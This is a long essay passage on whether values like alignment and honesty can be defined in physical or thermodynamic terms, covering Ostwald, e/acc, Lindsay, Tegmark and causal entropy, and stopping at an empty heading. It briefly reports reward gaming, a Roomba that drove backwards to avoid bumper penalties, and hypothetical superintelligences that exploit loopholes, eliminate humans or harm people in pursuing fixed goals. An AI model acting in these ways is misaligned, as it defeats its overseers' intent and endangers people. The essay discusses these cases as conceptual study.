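# Can alignment and other values be defined in physical or thermodynamic terms?

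## What a physical definition of a value would have to do

A physical definition of a value defines goodness, truthfulness or some other value using only physical quantities, such as energy, temperature, entropy or the positions of particles. More than a century ago, the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald based an ethics on saving usable energy. Physicists, biologists and neuroscientists have since made other proposals, and papers from 2025 and 2026 propose entropy measures for whether a language model is truthful, or whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned with what people want from it. Some proposals use a lot of mathematics, and a reader can follow all of it and still be unsure whether the quantity in the equation is the value the proposer set out to define.

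### Judging against a standard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* distinguishes normative claims, which guide action or attitude, from claims that only report how things are. Its example contrasts the thought "I shouldn't drink another Dr Pepper" with the thought "I've had two already". Likewise, a normative property concerns how things ought to be, or whether they are good or correct. Running four minutes behind the time signal is a plain fact about a clock, but being wrong is a normative property because a clock can only be wrong against a standard, in this case the correct time. The fairness of a price and the rudeness of a remark are normative for the same reason.

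Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend, or ought to want, it to pursue. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that asking whether a system is aligned requires knowing for whom, to what degree and by what standard. A robot that picks a lock exactly as a burglar intended is aligned with the burglar's instructions but with few other people's values. Researchers also disagree about which part of a system the standard applies to. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception in which an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning a system means making it better at its job.

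*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds the condition that people have to fix the standard before they see the outcome. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2000, and Transformers later contributed to severe harm. Anyone judging by consequences alone would have to relabel that system as misaligned, although neither the system nor its makers' intentions had changed.

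Calling a system truthful means holding it to a standard that somebody has to specify, even though whether a statement is true does not generally depend on what anyone wants. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system could feasibly have recognised as such. What counts as unacceptable varies with the context, and even a statement that is more likely true than false can fail if the system made it sound much more certain than that. Measuring the probability that a statement is false therefore does not settle whether it meets the standard. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* observes that people may also want an assistant to temper its truthfulness at times, for instance to protect someone's privacy.

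Honesty is saying what one believes, which is different from saying what is true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, discuss an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind". If the system doesn't know about the fault and answers "no wind" during a gale, it is honest, although its answer is false. It would be dishonest if it trusted the gauge but answered "windy" to mislead, even though that answer would be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. Its working definition of a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing presses it to lie. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has no operational definition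 where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

### Three things called a definition

Chemists in the eighteenth century disagreed about what water was made of, but they could agree that they were arguing about the stuff that flows in rivers, fills the oceans and falls as rain. *Defining Normativity* (Finlay, 2019), which gives this example, calls such a description an "effective definition". It gives the meaning of a word, or at least identifies what its users are talking about, so anyone who talks about something that doesn't fit it has changed the subject.

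"Water is H₂O" is a definition in another sense. Chemists had to discover it, because thinking about the meaning of the word "water" would not have revealed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity describes this as one property under two concepts, and notes that some philosophers expect the same of moral properties. For example, "bad" and "painful" could differ in meaning and still refer to a single property.

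A stand-in measure is weaker than a definition. It is a measurable quantity that tends to go with a property without being that property. Alignment research relies on stand-ins. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in, typically a record of which of two replies a human or another model had picked. Stand-ins are useful, but optimising for one tends to break its link with the goal, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Großmann points to experiments in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first improved a model's performance, measured by a better standard than that reward, and then made it worse.

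A paper that equates alignment with some entropy could be offering an account of the word's meaning, a stand-in for alignment, or an identity, and the burden of proof differs a lot between them. The claim fails as an account of meaning, because people use the word "aligned" correctly without knowing any thermodynamics. As a stand-in, the entropy only needs to correlate decently with alignment, and some exceptions are acceptable. An identity claim is far more ambitious. It requires some prior agreement on which systems are aligned, and a single genuine case where the entropy and alignment don't match is enough to refute it.

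### Entropy, free energy and the cost of erasing a bit

Thermodynamic entropy is a physical quantity in joules per kelvin. When a system changes slowly and reversibly from one state to another, its entropy changes by the heat it absorbs divided by its absolute temperature, added up along the way:

ΔS = ∫ dQ / T

Melting a kilogram of ice at 273 K takes about 334,000 joules of heat, so the meltwater has about 1,220 joules per kelvin more entropy than the ice had. Ludwig Boltzmann explained entropy in terms of atoms, as a constant, k, times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what an observer sees at large scale. (For a gas, the "number" is really a volume in the space of possible states.) This is the entropy in the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, except for fluctuations that are negligible in anything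 of everyday size.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For a system at constant temperature and volume, it is F = U − TS, the internal energy minus temperature times entropy. A lake holds a lot of thermal energy, but no engine can run on that energy if everything around the lake is at the same temperature. Dissipation is the loss of usable energy as heat, as when a car's brakes heat up while slowing it down. In some theories, the word is used more broadly for any loss that counts as waste.

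Shannon entropy comes from the theory of communication. It measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p ln p

Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, list five conditions that a reasonable measure of uncertainty might satisfy, and report that exactly one function meets all five. One condition is that the uncertainties of two independent messages add up. For a 90/10 split between two outcomes, the function gives (0.9 × 0.105) + (0.1 × 2.303), or about 0.325 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). An even split gives 0.693 nats, which is one bit, and certainty gives zero. Any 90/10 split gives 0.325 nats, whether it describes a forecast of rain, a bent coin or a language model choosing between two words.

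Variational free energy is a quantity from statistics that some neuroscientists apply to the brain. It has the same form as free energy in physics, an average "energy" minus an entropy, but its "energy" is the negative logarithm of a probability and its entropy is Shannon's. It is measured in nats. A low value means, roughly, that a system's guesses about hidden causes fit both its data and its model of how those causes produce data.

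A well-known link between information and heat comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that some logical operations must heat their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* explains the reasoning. A NOT operation is reversible because its output determines its input, but an AND operation is irreversible because three different pairs of inputs all give 0. A machine that performs an irreversible operation has to map many physical states to fewer, and Landauer held that the environment must gain entropy to compensate. The simplest case is resetting a bit. A bit can be stored as the position of one molecule in a box at a fixed temperature T, with a partition in the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Resetting the bit to 0, whatever its earlier value, involves removing the partition,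 reinserting it at the far right-hand end and pushing it slowly to the centre. The molecule keeps hitting the partition, so the push takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which becomes heat.

This minimum is the Landauer bound. Boltzmann's constant is exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, the value in BIPM's *SI unit* page on the kelvin (BIPM is the international bureau of weights and measures). At 300 K, a warm room, the bound is therefore

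1.380649 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) estimates that modern computers use about a billion times as much energy as Landauer's bound requires. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) notes that reaching the bound exactly would take an infinitely slow process. The philosopher of physics John Norton argues in *Eaters of the Lotus* that physicists have established Landauer's principle only for a restricted class of erasure procedures.

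### Why a shared formula is not a shared quantity

*Statistical Physics* (2013) repeats an often-told anecdote in which the mathematician John von Neumann advises Claude Shannon to call his measure "entropy" because nobody really knows what entropy is, so Shannon would have the edge in any debate. The advice has since caused a lot of confusion, but Shannon's measure does resemble entropy in physics. Frigg and Werndl confirm that the entropy the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had earlier written down for a gas differs from Shannon's continuous formula only by the factor k.

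But multiplying by k gives a physical entropy only if the probabilities range over the microscopic states of a physical system. The 0.325 nats of the 90/10 split become about 4.5 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, which has the right units for thermodynamics. If the 90% was the chance of rain tomorrow, though, the number doesn't describe any heat flow. *Variability as a better characterization of Shannon entropy* (2019) traces the difference to the concepts behind the two quantities, since thermodynamic entropy is based on heat and work while Shannon entropy is based on a distribution.

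Even with the right probabilities, Gibbs's entropy does not automatically match thermodynamic entropy. Frigg and Werndl write that physicists can connect the two only case by case; for an ideal gas in equilibrium, they agree up to an additive constant. Away from equilibrium they can differ. When a gas in one half of an insulated box spreads into the empty half, its thermodynamic entropy rises, but its Gibbs entropy, calculated in full detail, stays the same because of Liouville's theorem in mechanics. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* concludes that Gibbs's quantity is not thermodynamic entropy, and Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, argues that Shannon's measure is independent of the second law.

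Some physicists, such as Edwin Jaynes, draw the line less firmly. Jaynes held that statistical mechanics is about our knowledge of the world, and that entropy measures how much knowledge we lack. This brings the two notions closer, but the entropy of a gas still measures missing knowledge about the gas, while a language model's uncertainty over its next word is about words. If the same model runs on a cold chip and then on a hot one, the chip's thermodynamic entropy differs, but the 0.325 nats of uncertainty stay the same, barring hardware errors.

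### The appeal, and four questions

One reason to want a physical definition of a value is that people could measure the quantity without first settling their disputes about values. In the case of honesty, researchers would also benefit from a quantity they could measure in the machine itself. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method relying only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when the feedback is never mistaken.

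The other reason is that a physical target would stay fixed. A goal about "people" or "harm" depends on the system's model of the world containing something that corresponds to those words, and a system that learns a better theory may divide the world into different categories, though energy would presumably still be among them. Human preferences also change, and Großmann warns that AI systems may themselves change the preferences people later use to judge them. But a fixed target also has a drawback, because many norms of a few decades ago now look wrong, and a fixed target could not be improved in the same way.

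Whether any proposal delivers on this depends on how it answers four questions.

1. Is the quantity physical, or only similar in form? Units are a first clue, and what the probabilities are about is a better one. It also helps to ask whether the number would change if the same program ran on different hardware.

2. Where does its standard come from? A thermometer reading of 39 °C is bad news only given a view of what a healthy body is like. Many formulas contain a term for a goal, a target or a preferred state. If a person had to supply that term, the physics measures the distance to a standard that it did not provide.

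3. Can a bad system score well, or a good one badly? Quanta Magazine tells of a programmer who wanted a Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, and set up a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised hits on the front bumper. The Roomba took to driving backwards. Its score was excellent.

4. If the quantity and the value coincide, does that give anyone a reason to act? In chess there is a reason to castle early, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, reasons of this kind may have no genuine claim on us in the way that loyalty to a friend does. A physical quantity could likewise supply a clear rule that nobody is obliged to care about. The is-ought gap, the claim that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is alone, makes the question pressing even for those who accept supervenience, on which two things cannot differ in value without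 also differing in some other respect, such as their physical state.

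## Commands drawn from the laws of energy: Ostwald and effective accelerationism

Ostwald won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909 for his work on catalysis, equilibria and reaction rates. For much of his career he also held that the physical world was ultimately made of energy, not atoms. This doctrine, called energetics, did badly as physics. Boltzmann argued against it at a meeting in Lübeck in 1895, and in 1908 Ostwald accepted that atoms exist after experiments on the jittering of small particles in liquids. By then he was already applying energetics to law, language and society.

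### The energetic imperative

Ostwald started from the second law of thermodynamics. Energy is conserved, but free energy dissipates and can't be recovered. At first he compared this loss, more or less playfully, to the sin against the Holy Ghost, which is never forgiven. Later he decided that all cultural activity is an attempt to limit the loss so that people can use the energy for their own ends. He drew from this the rule "Vergeude keine Energie, verwerte sie" ("waste no energy, put it to use"), which he called the energetic imperative. In 1912 he published some fifty essays under that title, *Der energetische Imperativ*.

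The name "energetic imperative" plays on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that could serve as a general law. Ostwald came to think his own rule was superior because it covers everything a person does, while Kant's covers only how people treat each other. He also derived fairness from his rule, reasoning that an unfair act provokes opposition, which disperses energy.

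That derivation works only if the victims resist. A landlord who overcharges tenants so subtly that none of them notices provokes no opposition and wastes no energy. Under the energetic imperative, overcharging is therefore wrong only when tenants notice and resist, although most people would call it equally unfair either way.

### Happiness in joules squared

In a lecture in Vienna in 1904, which Ostwald (1905) published as *Theorie des Glücks*, he offered a formula for happiness:

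G = (E + W)(E − W) = E² − W²

G stands for *Glück*, German for happiness. E is the energy a person spends willingly, and W is the energy they spend against their will. Ostwald meant physical energy, so E and W are both in joules. The first bracket is the total energy spent, and the second is the energy spent willingly minus the energy spent unwillingly.

Suppose Anna spends 10 megajoules in a day, 8 of them willingly and 2 unwillingly. Her happiness is 10 × (8 − 2) = 60. Bruno spends 20 megajoules, 12 willingly and 8 unwillingly, so his is 20 × (12 − 8) = 80. Bruno comes out happier, even though he spent 40% of his effort on things he didn't want to do.

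Boltzmann (1905) replied the following year in *Entgegnung auf einen von Prof. Ostwald über das Glück gehaltenen Vortrag*, objecting that the formula was arbitrary and, in particular, that Ostwald had given no reason for the squares. The objection is serious, because without the squares happiness would be E − W, and Anna would beat Bruno by 6 to 4. We could use a calorimeter to measure how many joules each of them spent, but that would not determine which formula to use.

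Boltzmann also rejected the reduction of happiness to physical energetics. The formula does not really achieve that reduction, because the amount of energy is physical but its sign depends on psychology. Walking a kilometre takes about the same energy whether the walker is going to a party or to the dentist, and the walker's attitude determines whether that energy counts toward E or W. The formula also gives a score close to zero to someone who spends a blissful afternoon in a hammock, because lying there takes little energy.

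### Weber on lamps, tables and hangings

Ostwald's measure for culture as a whole was an efficiency, the *Güteverhältnis*, which English translators render as "goodness proportion". It is the usable energy obtained divided by the raw energy put in, and it is always below 1. In Ostwald's example a petroleum lamp manages 2% and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle 10%. He thought law and order was an improvement of the same kind, because it does away with the energy people waste on fighting. According to *Ostwald, Weber und die 'energetischen Grundlagen' der Kulturwissenschaft*, he also ranked science as the highest form of culture because it achieves the most for the least energy. (Ostwald was, of course, a scientist.)

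The sociologist Max Weber reviewed the theory in 1909, in an essay that appeared in English as *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1984). The review is very rude but contains several good counterexamples. Weber pointed out that economic costs do not simply follow energy use, since factories were replacing craftsmen even though human muscle turned chemical energy into work more efficiently than the best generators of the day. By the goodness proportion, the best painter would be the one who painted fastest. A beautifully made table takes a great deal of energy to produce but holds no more calories than a lump of wood of the same size.

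Ostwald had also recommended treatments for criminals, so Weber worked out what punishment would look like if energy were the only consideration. Prisons use energy on walls and guards, while flogging and hanging use very little. Since Ostwald wanted to preserve offenders' capacity for work, the best policy by this standard would be to flog the useful ones, above all the chemists, and to hang pensioners, philologists and historians. Ostwald would have to either accept this monstrous policy or admit that he was judging punishments by something other than energy.

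Weber also asked where Ostwald's concern for the species came from. Ostwald had written that the general problem of living things is to secure the longest possible life, with the species counted as one collective being. Weber saw no basis in energetics for counting the species this way, and he could not see how a duty towards it would ever follow from an efficiency ratio.

In *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, Stewart blames Weber's review for sociologists largely ignoring Ostwald, and argues that Ostwald matters to the sociology of energy. That argument seems compatible with Weber's best points, because a society's energy supply can explain a lot about how it works whether or not anyone has a duty to raise the goodness proportion.

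### From "is" to "ought"

Weber's question about the species is one case of a more general problem. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morals repeatedly move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the step. The is-ought gap takes its name from this remark.

In *Dernières pensées* (1917), the mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that a scientific morality is impossible for a "purely grammatical" reason. If both premises of an argument are in the indicative, the conclusion is too. Scientific principles and experimental results are always in the indicative, so no combination of them can produce a command such as "do this".

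Logicians have found exceptions to the rule that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". For example, "water boils" implies that either water boils or everyone ought to save energy, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its parts is true. Arthur Prior made this sort of argument in 1960. It shows that the rule needs careful wording, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to save energy.

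Ostwald could instead add a premise. Poincaré allowed for this and gave the valid pattern: do this; one cannot do this without doing that; therefore do that. Ostwald's argument might go as follows.

1. Make society prosper.
2. Society cannot prosper unless people avoid wasting energy.
3. Therefore, avoid wasting energy.

The argument is valid, and Ostwald came close to making it when he described fairness as the answer to a question about the limits the second law sets on a society's prosperity. But the second premise is false as it stands, because societies have prospered while wasting enormous amounts of energy. A true version would be weaker, perhaps that a society cannot prosper if it runs out of usable energy, and would support only a rule against running out.

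The other weakness is that the argument's moral force now comes entirely from its first premise, which isn't about energy. Saving energy has become a means to prosperity, so where the two conflict, prosperity takes priority. For example, a town would be right to keep its streetlights on all night to prevent accidents. Kant would have called such a rule a hypothetical imperative, one that binds people only if they want the end it serves, but this rule was supposed to outrank the categorical imperative.

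To keep energy central to his ethics, Ostwald would need "do not waste energy" as his first premise, which he would then be assuming without any support from physics. His last option is to claim that being good and conserving usable energy are the same property. He would then need no inference, but he would have to defend the identity, and G. E. Moore aimed his open question argument at claims of this type.

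Science can still be useful to ethics. Poincaré compared morality to an engine in which feelings supply the steam and science supplies the rods and gears. For example, science could show that two goals people thought were in conflict can only be reached together.

### From dissipative adaptation to the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its founding notes, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, present the movement as a conclusion from physics. The argument runs like this:

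1. Life arose through "dissipative adaptation", a process described by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
3. Replication and evolution are special cases of this, and intelligence is a faster version of it, since it lets living things spot patterns that lead to resources.
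4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones.
5. People should therefore help this process along, and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

The first four steps describe the world, correctly or not, but the fifth is an instruction. Poincaré answered this kind of argument a century earlier, when he imagined a metaphysician urging people to conform to a general law of being. He wrote that the metaphysician would not have the last word, because one could always reply that one prefers to obey one's own particular law.

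The terms also change on the way to step 5. Early in the notes, the universe favours turning free energy into *entropy*, but by the time the notes reach the will of the universe, civilisation is turning free energy into *utility*. These are very different, because a forest fire turns a great deal of free energy into entropy and is of little use to anyone. The word "utility" makes the goal attractive, but utility, unlike entropy, has no definition in joules per kelvin.

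The founders also appeal to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that societies should maintain variety and avoid heavy regulation. There may be good arguments for that, but fitness in Fisher's theorem means reproductive success, and only the variance that offspring inherit counts. To apply the theorem to companies, the founders would need to show that companies inherit something similar and, which is harder, that the fittest company does people the most good.

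One reader replied to the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the ecosystem. The analogy isn't entirely fair, because the founders favour growing intelligence and not decay as such, but it is hard to see what in the physics rules out the doctor's reasoning.

### What England's result predicts

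England's work deserves a closer look, because step 2 goes well beyond it. In a 2013 paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, he considered a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T that can change from one large-scale state to another and back. His inequality is

Q/T + ΔS ≥ k ln(p₁/p₂)

Q is the average heat the system releases during the change, ΔS is the change in its internal entropy, p₁ is the probability of the change in a given time, and p₂ is the probability of the reverse change. The left-hand side is the total entropy produced. The minimum average entropy production is higher when a change is much more likely than its reverse. For example, a change that is 1,000 times as likely as its reverse must produce at least k × ln 1,000, or about 6.9k, of entropy on average.

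For something that copies itself, the ratio becomes g/δ, where g is the rate of copying and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into raw materials. If a molecule copies itself once an hour and reverts about once every four years (35,000 hours), the ratio is about 35,000. Its natural logarithm is about 10.5, so making each copy must produce at least 10.5k of entropy. At 300 K, with no change in internal entropy, this means about 4.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat, roughly 15 times the Landauer bound. For a molecule that reverts every ten hours, the minimum is less than a quarter of that.

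England's inequality sets a minimum on the entropy produced when something replicates, but a system can produce that much entropy without replicating. A candle, for example, produces far more entropy than a bacterium but doesn't copy itself. The inequality limits how fast a replicator of given durability can copy itself while releasing a given amount of heat. It doesn't imply that replicators will appear, or that the ones producing the most entropy will outcompete the others.

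The word "exponentially" in the founders' second step probably comes from a theorem by Gavin Crooks that England built on. Crooks showed that the odds of a process running forwards rather than backwards grow exponentially with the entropy it produces. A bonfire, for example, is overwhelmingly more likely to burn than to run in reverse. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reversal, so it gives no reason to expect a process that produces more entropy, such as a bonfire, over a different process that produces less.

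Dissipative adaptation, which England set out in 2015, compares different outcomes. When something keeps shaking or heating a clump of matter in a particular pattern, the clump occasionally absorbs enough energy to get over a barrier into a new shape. If that energy then escapes as heat, the clump may be unable to change back. Over time it can drift into shapes that look well suited to absorbing energy from that pattern.

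This idea may help to explain how lifelike behaviour gets started. However, the relative odds of two shapes in England's analysis also depend on how much energy each shape stores and how easily the clump can reach that shape, so high dissipation makes a shape more likely only if these other factors don't outweigh it. In 2021 England and colleagues reported that small flapping robots confined to a ring tended to settle into coordinated motions where random forces knocked them about least, which is a different rule from "capture the most energy".

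England seems unlikely to support deriving values from his theory. Dan Brown's 2017 novel *Origin* includes a fictional version of him, whose theory helps a futurist argue that science has made God irrelevant. England, who is religious, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that this misunderstood both the scientific method and the purpose of the Bible. He has also stressed that physics does not itself distinguish living things from non-living ones; people bring that distinction to physics from outside. The column predates e/acc by several years and is about God rather than growth, but the objection carries over fairly easily. If physics does not identify which things are alive, it will not identify which civilisations are "greater and smarter" either.

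### The argument from survival

Verdon answers the is-ought charge by arguing that cultures that want to expand will outcompete those that don't, so eventually only value systems that favour growth will survive.

As a prediction, this is plausible in some conditions and wrong in others. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. Catholic monasteries also require it, but they have lasted for well over a thousand years by recruiting people from outside. Growth can also be fatal. Yeast in a sealed bottle of grape juice multiplies until its own alcohol kills it, and a tumour that outgrows all the tissue around it dies when the patient does.

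Even if the prediction is right, it establishes only which values will be common, not which ones we should hold. If a cruel empire were certain to conquer its neighbours, its values would survive, but the neighbours would have no reason to admire them. Weber mocked an argument of the same form in 1909. The historian Ludo Moritz Hartmann had predicted that history was moving towards collective ownership, and concluded that people should act to serve that process. Weber replied that the tycoons Rockefeller and Morgan must then be ethically admirable, since socialist theory treated their giant companies as early steps towards socialism. Hartmann forecast socialism and Verdon forecasts capitalism, so at least one of them is wrong, but both infer a duty from a forecast.

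Verdon could try to close the gap by adding a premise. "Adopt whatever values will win" would close it, but few people would accept that premise once they thought about the empire. "Make sure that your own values survive" is much more reasonable. Someone who cares about art or kindness has a reason to want a society strong enough to protect them, and a movement that ignores survival may not last long enough to do any good. But this premise supports only as much growth as is needed to protect the values people already have, and it would count against growth that endangered them.

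The founders see little conflict here because they expect the systems that are fit to be the same ones that are valuable. They say there is no need to worry about highly intelligent "zombies", systems with no consciousness, because conscious intelligence will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. The notes give no calculation to support this, and England's inequality does not refer to consciousness. If unconscious machines were better at capturing energy, following the will of the universe would mean handing the future to them. Anyone who considers that a disaster is judging it by a standard other than thermodynamics.

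### Lindsay's opposite command

In 1959 the American physicist Robert Bruce Lindsay proposed a "thermodynamic imperative". The second law describes a natural drift from order to disorder, which living things resist for a while by building up order locally. Lindsay concluded that people should fight the drift by creating as much order around them as they can.

Ostwald read the second law as a reason to avoid wasting energy, Lindsay as a reason to resist the increase of entropy, and the e/acc founders as a tendency to go along with. The three readings lead to different judgments about a household freezer. Freezing a kilogram of water lowers its entropy by about 1,220 joules per kelvin. If the freezer uses 100,000 joules of electricity, it releases 434,000 joules of heat into the kitchen, which at 293 K raises the entropy there by about 1,480 joules per kelvin. Total entropy therefore rises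 by about 260 joules per kelvin. Lindsay would approve of freezing the water because it creates local order. Ostwald would want a more efficient freezer. Someone who took the founders' remarks about entropy literally would want a less efficient one, although their remarks about utility favor efficiency.

All three could be right about the second law. Both freezers obey it, as does a kitchen with no freezer, so nobody can break the law by ignoring any of the imperatives. The law also cannot entail all three commands, because they conflict about which freezer to buy. A defender of e/acc might answer that the other two are wrong and that the law supports only growth. But the defender would then have to say what Lindsay got wrong, and the mistake would have to be about what is worth wanting, not about thermodynamics.

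## Goals stated as physical quantities: Tegmark's challenge

Ostwald, Lindsay and the e/acc founders each tried to derive a command from a law of physics. The physicist Max Tegmark instead started by asking what goal people could safely give to an AI far more intelligent than they are. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that only goals stated in physical terms are sure to keep their meaning, and that nobody has yet found one worth pursuing.

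### How a goal can lose its meaning

Tegmark was responding to plans for "friendly AI", a superintelligent system designed to safeguard humanity and its values. These plans assume that the system will keep its goals while it improves itself. This is plausible, since most people would refuse a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones. But a self-improving system also has a reason to improve its model of the world, and in doing so it may discover that one of its goals refers to nothing.

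Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it promotes compassion and church attendance. Then it learns how human consciousness works and concludes that there are no souls. It is now unclear what the AI should do. Tegmark thinks that an AI could likewise discover that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible is undefined. His argument has three steps.

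1. As an AI's understanding grows, a goal stated in human terms may turn out to be undefined.
2. Only goals stated in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay defined.
3. Nobody has found a physical goal that is also desirable.

Souls are an extreme case, since a concept can remain usable after science changes how we understand it. People kept the word "sunrise" after they learned that the Earth turns, and an AI that found that pain is a pattern of nerve signals would still have pain to relieve. The first step is only the claim that a goal *may* turn out to be undefined. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen.

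The second step is too strong. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and an AI told to maximise caloric would have had the same problem as the one told to save souls. Energy and entropy have a much better record than caloric, but physics can still be revised, so it is hard to call goals stated in its terms "guaranteed". Tegmark points out that a complete physical goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and that time may not have a well-defined end.

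Tegmark also worries that an AI that understood where its goal came from might find it banal and look for loopholes, much as people who know that evolution shaped them to reproduce still use contraceptives. A physical definition would not remove this worry. People who use contraceptives know what reproduction is, so an AI could presumably disregard a goal stated in joules just as easily.

### Six candidates

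For the third step, Tegmark lists quantities that could probably be defined in terms of particles, and he finds fault with only two. The first is entropy, which rises in a closed system whatever anyone does. Without gravity, the system ends in "heat death", a uniform state in which nothing changes. The second is the amount of consciousness in the universe, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed measuring as "integrated information". Maximising it could mean preferring 10 billion people in unbearable pain to 9 billion happy ones.

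Tegmark leaves the other four open, saying only that it is hard to see why physics would single out one of them. One is the fraction of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. Tegmark fears that a superintelligence with a precise physical goal would achieve it better by eliminating us, but if the chosen organism were humans, it would instead keep enormous numbers of us alive. Because the goal measures only human matter, however, the superintelligence would have no reason to keep us conscious and would have a reason to make us heavier. Someone would also have to decide whether embryos and corpses count.

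The next two candidates are the AI's ability to predict the future and the computing capacity of the universe. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, considers a longer list of goals that don't mention people, and describes what might go wrong with each. An AI that maximised its intelligence, in the sense of predicting well, could consume the solar system to do so. One that maximised its knowledge might torture people to measure their tolerance of pain, and one that maximised energy production might turn the Earth into a nuclear furnace. Özkural still calls the usual arguments that AI will cause human extinction implausible, and he thinks that combinations of goals, with limits on space and resources, could work much better. That may be right, but someone would have to weight the goals, for example by deciding how much knowledge is worth how much life.

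### Causal entropy

The last of the six candidates is causal entropy, which Tegmark describes as a proxy for future opportunities. It is the most attractive of the six because most people want opportunities. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed it in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013) as a link between intelligence and thermodynamics.

A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack. Physicists call this an entropic force, and it equals the temperature times the rate at which entropy changes with position. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the arrangements available now with the paths a system could take over the next τ seconds:

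S_c = −k ∫ Pr(path | present state) ln Pr(path | present state) d(path)

F = T_c ∇S_c

S_c is the entropy of the possible paths, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The gradient ∇S_c gives the direction and steepness of the increase in S_c, so the force F pushes the system towards states with more varied futures. T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force.

As a rough illustration, suppose a robot in a corridor of five squares can stay put or move to a neighbouring square at each step. Over two steps it has 5 possible paths from an end square, 8 from the square next to it and 9 from the middle. If all paths from a given square are equally likely, the path entropies are 1.61k, 2.08k and 2.20k, so a causal entropic force would push the robot towards the middle.

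Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre. In another, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, although the force acted only on the cart. They say this is because the cart can move an upright pole to any other angle with little energy, so more futures are reachable.

The third simulation was a tool-use puzzle, modelled on tests for chimpanzees and crows. A large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. Under the force, the large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first one. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled an object within reach by pushing down together on the two handles of a string, though neither simulation specified retrieval as a goal.

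Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula doesn't explain the first two results. If someone tosses a coin before each step to choose between left and right, ten tosses give 1,024 equally likely paths, with an entropy of about 6.93k, wherever the walk begins. When path entropy is the same everywhere, the force is zero. The formula gives a force in the corridor robot example only because the robot has fewer moves at the ends. In the published simulations, the random kicks were equally strong everywhere and particles bounced elastically off the walls, so on Kappen's analysis the force would be zero.

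Treating time as continuous does not fix the formula, because the path entropy then becomes infinite. Kappen shows that one could instead measure the entropy relative to a reference motion, but the original paper doesn't specify one. He allows that variables hidden from the calculation might explain the tool-use and cooperation results. So even if the simulations show something interesting about behaviour, they may not show that it follows from the stated law.

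The quantity is also less clearly physical than its units suggest. Its probabilities are at least about the paths of physical objects, unlike those for a language model's next word. But the experimenters chose T_c rather than measuring it, and interesting behaviour appeared only when kT_c exceeded the energy of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. They also chose τ, which had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. And they added the force to the simulations by hand, though they suggest that animals able to estimate it might have an evolutionary advantage. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of animals, treats the principle as an assertion about our knowledge of where a system will go, much as Jaynes treated ordinary entropy.

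### Maximum occupancy

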